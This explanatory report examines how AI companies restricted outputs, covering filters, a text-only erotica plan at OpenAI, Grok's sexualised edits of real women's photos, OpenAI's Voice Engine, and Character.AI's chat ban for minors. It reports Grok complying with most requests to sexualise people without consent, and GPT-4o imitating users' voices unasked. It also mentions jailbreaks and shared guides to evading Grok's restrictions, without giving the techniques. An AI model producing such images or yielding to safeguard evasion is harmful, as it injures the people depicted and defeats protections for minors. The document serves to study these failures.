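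Even a low rate of false alarms matters on a large service. A filter that makes no errors on 200 test images could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent. In every million images, if one in 1,000 were harmful, a filter with that rate would catch about 908 of the 1,000 harmful images and wrongly block nearly 15,000 harmless ones. A company might loosen the filter to avoid annoying customers, but that would let more harmful images through. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, still defeat some output filters.

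A company can repair a filter on its own servers, as xAI tried to do with Grok, but Kumar and colleagues note that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass one. Training a model to refuse is more durable because it changes the model's parameters, but users can undo it with further training.

Open-weight image generators limit what any hosted service can achieve by removing image output. Someone with the skill and determination to run one at home, as Steven Anderegg allegedly did, loses little when a popular chatbot becomes text-only. The restriction has more effect on impulsive users, such as some of the adolescents who make fake images of classmates. It may stop fewer of them as coding agents make open models easier to install and websites offer them ready to use. How fast this is happening is unclear, because these tests measure what models can do, not what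 users do when a service won't give them images.

### Which restrictions last

| Restriction | On a company's servers | On a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| No image or voice component | Lasts against realistic fakes if the model can't reach a generator; leaks drawings | Lasts until the user adds a component |
| Component switched off or tool withheld | Lasts as long as the company wants it to | User can reverse it |
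| Filter or training to refuse | Partial, and needs constant repair | User can remove or weaken it |
| Law | Can outlast changes in software, but only deters | Deters, if people expect to be caught |

The most durable technical restriction is to host a model that has no image or voice component and no access to one elsewhere. This can bound the realistic fakes that one service produces, even as the model gets better at writing. Switching a component off can work just as well until the company switches it back on. Filters reduce harm without bounding it, because their success depends on what people request and how well the filter recognises the results.

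Laws also apply to people who run models at home, but they are a weak deterrent when an offender acts in private and leaves little evidence. The British ban on abuse-image generators at least seems to cover models adapted to write code that produces such images.

The firmest restriction, using a model that cannot make images at all, may become less common if developers increasingly build single networks that generate both text and images. A company that wanted such a model might then have to choose an older or less capable one, and most would probably take the better model and disable its image output.

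## What happened when companies restricted outputs

OpenAI planned to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults but not generate erotic images, audio or video, then shelved the feature in March 2026 before release. Other restrictions took effect: xAI limited the images its chatbot Grok would make, OpenAI kept a voice-cloning model from the public, and Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters. Each company chose what to restrict and when, so these cases are better evidence of what followed the restrictions than of what the restrictions caused.

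### OpenAI's adult mode

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the feature in October 2025 and promised it for December. Two months earlier, he had said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar". The investor Mark Cuban objected that he didn't see how OpenAI could keep minors out. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman answered such critics by comparing the plan to age limits on R-rated films.

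OpenAI also introduced a group of outside advisers on the day of the announcement. Their role included helping to define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI briefed the advisers on the adult mode in January 2026, and that they unanimously objected after the company had told them it would go ahead.

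The text-only limit became public in March. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described the planned output as smut rather than pornography. The limit applied at launch, so OpenAI may not have meant it to be permanent.

All eight advisers had warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One of them, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Both objections apply to text, so removing pictures and voice does not address them. They are also consistent with the trial evidence, which showed no significant difference in dependence between text and voice. OpenAI staff raised similar concerns about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss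 of real relationships.

To keep minors out, OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. At one point, it misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would have given 12 million of them access. If one in 20 of those had looked for erotica, 600,000 minors a week would have found it. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

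The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports an error rate of about 10 per cent among users in general. That rate could include adults whom the software took for minors as well as minors it took for adults, so it doesn't correct the 12 per cent figure. A company can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other, unless it improves the software or asks for identity documents.

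The text-only limit would have changed what minors misclassified as adults received, but not how many gained access. That change matters if explicit pictures are worse for children than explicit stories. British law would also have required less of OpenAI, because the duty to keep children away from pornography doesn't cover writing.

The text was hard to control too. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added such content to the training data, the models also wrote about illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. Writing about an illegal act is often lawful, but the company was also struggling to block scenes of child abuse, which can be criminal even in prose. Even with output limited to text, OpenAI would therefore have needed to restrict its content, and that restriction was already letting some prohibited material through before launch.

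Some investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". In late March the company told the Financial Times that it was putting the adult mode on hold indefinitely and wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment first. By September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), it had no launch date, though OpenAI had not ruled it out. The mode appears not to have launched by early December.

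OpenAI has restricted how ChatGPT talks to minors. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version launched in August that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. OpenAI applies it to every user it identifies as under 18. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play, but the linked parent accounts received no alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts.

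Age prediction did badly in the same tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The tests used too few accounts to give an error rate comparable with the 12 per cent. Still, a user's own statement is about the easiest evidence of age for a system to act on.

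Nobody can calculate leakage or substitution for the adult mode, because it had no users. Shelving it didn't drive anyone away from ChatGPT, since ChatGPT had not been offering explicit erotica. OpenAI gave up the chance to attract people who already used other services. The futurist Tracey Follows predicts in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* that smaller, more entrepreneurial companies will take this market. If their safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's would have been, shelving the feature could have left some adults worse off. That is a reasonable argument for launching it, but no figures support it, and it doesn't apply to minors who would first have encountered such material through ChatGPT.

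### Grok's pictures

In late December 2025, the social network X let users alter any photograph posted there by asking Grok, a chatbot that belongs to the same company. Many asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Three groups estimated the scale, and the table converts their figures to hourly rates.

| Who counted | Period | Sexualised images per hour |
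|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days to 8 January | About 11,400 |
| The New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | At least 8,300 (women only) |
| The researcher Genevieve Oh, for Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5–6 January | About 6,700 |

The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is close given that each group defined "sexualised" differently. The first estimate implies about 3 million images in total, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 figure a minimum and describes the images as CSAM. But the figure is extrapolated from roughly 100 pictures in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers also judged how old people looked and whether the pictures were sexualised,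 not whether they broke the law.

X first responded by threatening users, which left Grok's output unchanged. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. Journalists quickly found that anyone could still edit pictures for free in the separate Grok app and on Grok's website. The British government called the change insulting to victims because it turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

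On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Within days, The Guardian used the standalone Grok app to turn photographs of clothed women into sexualised videos. It posted one on X, and no moderator intervened.

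Reuters ran the most systematic check. Nine of its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January, though with samples this small the difference could be due to chance. By then, Grok's public account was producing fewer such pictures.

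In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Users were also sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. Salvatico (2026), in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos*, adds that people were still making explicit pictures and videos with Grok, so the site was not just failing to delete old ones.

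These checks measure how often a determined user succeeds, which is only part of leakage. If the average picture does the same harm before and after a restriction, then

$$\ell = \frac{\text{requests after}}{\text{requests before}} \times \frac{\text{success rate after}}{\text{success rate before}}$$

The Reuters tests suggest that the second fraction is about 0.82 if the mid-January rate stands in for the unrestricted system. This assumption probably overstates leakage, because some restrictions were already in place by then. Nobody outside the company knows the first fraction. Leakage would be about 8 per cent if the restrictions cut requests by nine-tenths, and about 82 per cent if every user moved to the app. The harm per picture probably fell as well, because the app did not automatically post its output under the victim's photograph.

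Bloomberg's figures give a rough idea of how far other sites could replace Grok. While Grok was posting 6,700 sexualised images an hour, five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. Even if each site made that many, their combined output would have had to grow 17-fold to match Grok's. This suggests that much of the demand came from how easy and public Grok made the abuse. A user who joined a craze by typing a reply may not look for a specialist tool once it ends. However, the count misses images that people make privately, including with open-weight models, so the alternatives had more capacity than these figures show.

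Grok is weak evidence against modality restrictions, because xAI never used one. It charged for images, filtered them and blocked some by country, but Grok never stopped making images. If X had removed image editing from the whole service, the app could not have let prohibited edits through. Content rules can also work better than xAI's did. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused.

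Regulators acted quickly at first, but their findings have been much slower. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after X promised more safeguards. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation that month that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, and the European Commission opened one later in the month. In October Ofcom warned X about its handling of hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but no regulator's final decision on Grok's pictures appears to be public in Britain or the European Union. New British and European laws on generators of intimate images came sooner than any such decision.

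On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company, SpaceX (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Their central allegation is that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*). No court has ruled on it. If the cases reach trial, the states may obtain internal counts of requests and blocked images, which would supply the missing figure for the fraction of requests blocked.

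### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that its Voice Engine model could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company decided not to release the model widely because of the risk of misuse, but it let a few partners test it if they agreed not to imitate anyone without consent. The model already produced the preset voices that ChatGPT used to read its answers aloud. OpenAI was therefore restricting the imitation of particular people's voices, not audio as a whole.

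In August 2024, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o, which gave ChatGPT a newer voice mode, did not always keep to the approved voice. On rare occasions in testing, it imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added a filter that compares the output with the approved voice, and reported that the filter caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. This is one of the few figures a company has published on how often such a restriction fails, but OpenAI both designed and graded the test.

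Other companies were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI made its announcement. ElevenLabs had offered it since 2023. In January 2024, two months before the announcement, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. A year later, Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical check on whether the speaker had consented.

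A determined fraudster therefore lost little when OpenAI withheld Voice Engine. The decision may have mattered more for casual misuse, since ChatGPT had far more users than any specialist service, and many of those users would never have looked for a cloning tool. No published data show how many people would have misused Voice Engine or how many used a rival instead.

OpenAI has since relaxed the restriction. In September 2025, its video app Sora let people record their face and voice and decide who could put them in generated videos. Around the end of that year, OpenAI began offering custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker consenting. Sora's closure, announced in March 2026, ended the app's face and voice feature, and OpenAI does not appear to have made Voice Engine generally available by December 2026. Requiring a consent recording addresses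 the harm better than banning audio would, because it distinguishes a voice actor's paid work from an imitation of someone's mother.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI did the reverse of a text-only rule by removing written conversation for users under 18 while keeping pictures and video. In October 2025 it announced that these users would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited their chat to two hours a day and gradually reduced the allowance. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories, and the company added a format in which they pick from set choices as an illustrated story unfolds.

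Character.AI's decision to offer children stories with set choices instead of open-ended chat makes sense given the lawsuits it faced, which concerned attachment and dangerous replies. In these stories, a child can't confide in a character and receive an improvised answer. The decision restricts interaction rather than modality, since chat and stories may both consist mostly of text.

Character.AI said that minors made up less than 10 per cent of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so the ban affected at most about 2 million people, based on the ages users had given. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* describes tests conducted before the ban by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which testers easily got round Character.AI's protections for teenagers. For the ban, the company introduced its own age-prediction software, backed by an outside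 identity-checking service. No independent measurement of how many minors kept chatting appears to be public. If the new checks missed 12 per cent of minors, as OpenAI's once did, up to 240,000 would have kept access.

Teenagers who lost access had plenty of alternatives, and many probably already had another chatbot on their phones. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers that ended shortly before the ban, 9 per cent used Character.AI and 59 per cent used ChatGPT. But a general assistant is an imperfect replacement for a favourite character, especially now that ChatGPT's version for teenagers avoids romantic language. Measuring substitution would require following the same young people before and after November 2025, and no published study appears to have done so.

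### What these cases can't separate

None of these restrictions had a control group. If complaints about Grok fell in February, X's filter might have worked, or users might have tired of the craze, become afraid of prosecution or learned to keep the pictures private. X blocked the feature only in some countries, so similar users elsewhere could have served as a comparison group. But that would require counts for each country, and people can use a VPN to appear to be in another country.

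Companies also tend to change several things at once. Character.AI introduced a time limit, new age checks, a ban and a replacement format within about a month. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced detection software, messages that interrupt harmful behaviour, guidance for developers and help for investigators together. Companies have good reason to do everything they can for children as soon as possible, but if abuse then falls, nobody will know which measure other companies should copy.

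What the public learns depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI itself reported its voice filter's success, whereas The Wall Street Journal revealed the age-prediction error. Journalists and campaigners usually look for failures, so their checks have the opposite bias. The dozens of deepfakes Wired reported show that Grok's safeguards had gaps, but not what share of attempts the safeguards stopped.

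The cases also influenced one another. Axios reports that Grok's failures worried OpenAI's investors before the company shelved its adult mode, so a scandal over generated images helped stop a product that had no image generation. OpenAI also closed Sora that week, but as a commercial decision rather than a safety restriction. The Next Web attributes the closure partly to the app's heavy use of computing power.

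A company could answer most of these questions easily. It could introduce a restriction in randomly chosen regions a few weeks apart, publish the number of requests and harmful outputs before and after, and let outside researchers check a sample. It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard against child abuse for an experiment, but that objection wouldn't apply to staggering the launch of a feature the company already planned to release, such as voice cloning or an adult mode.
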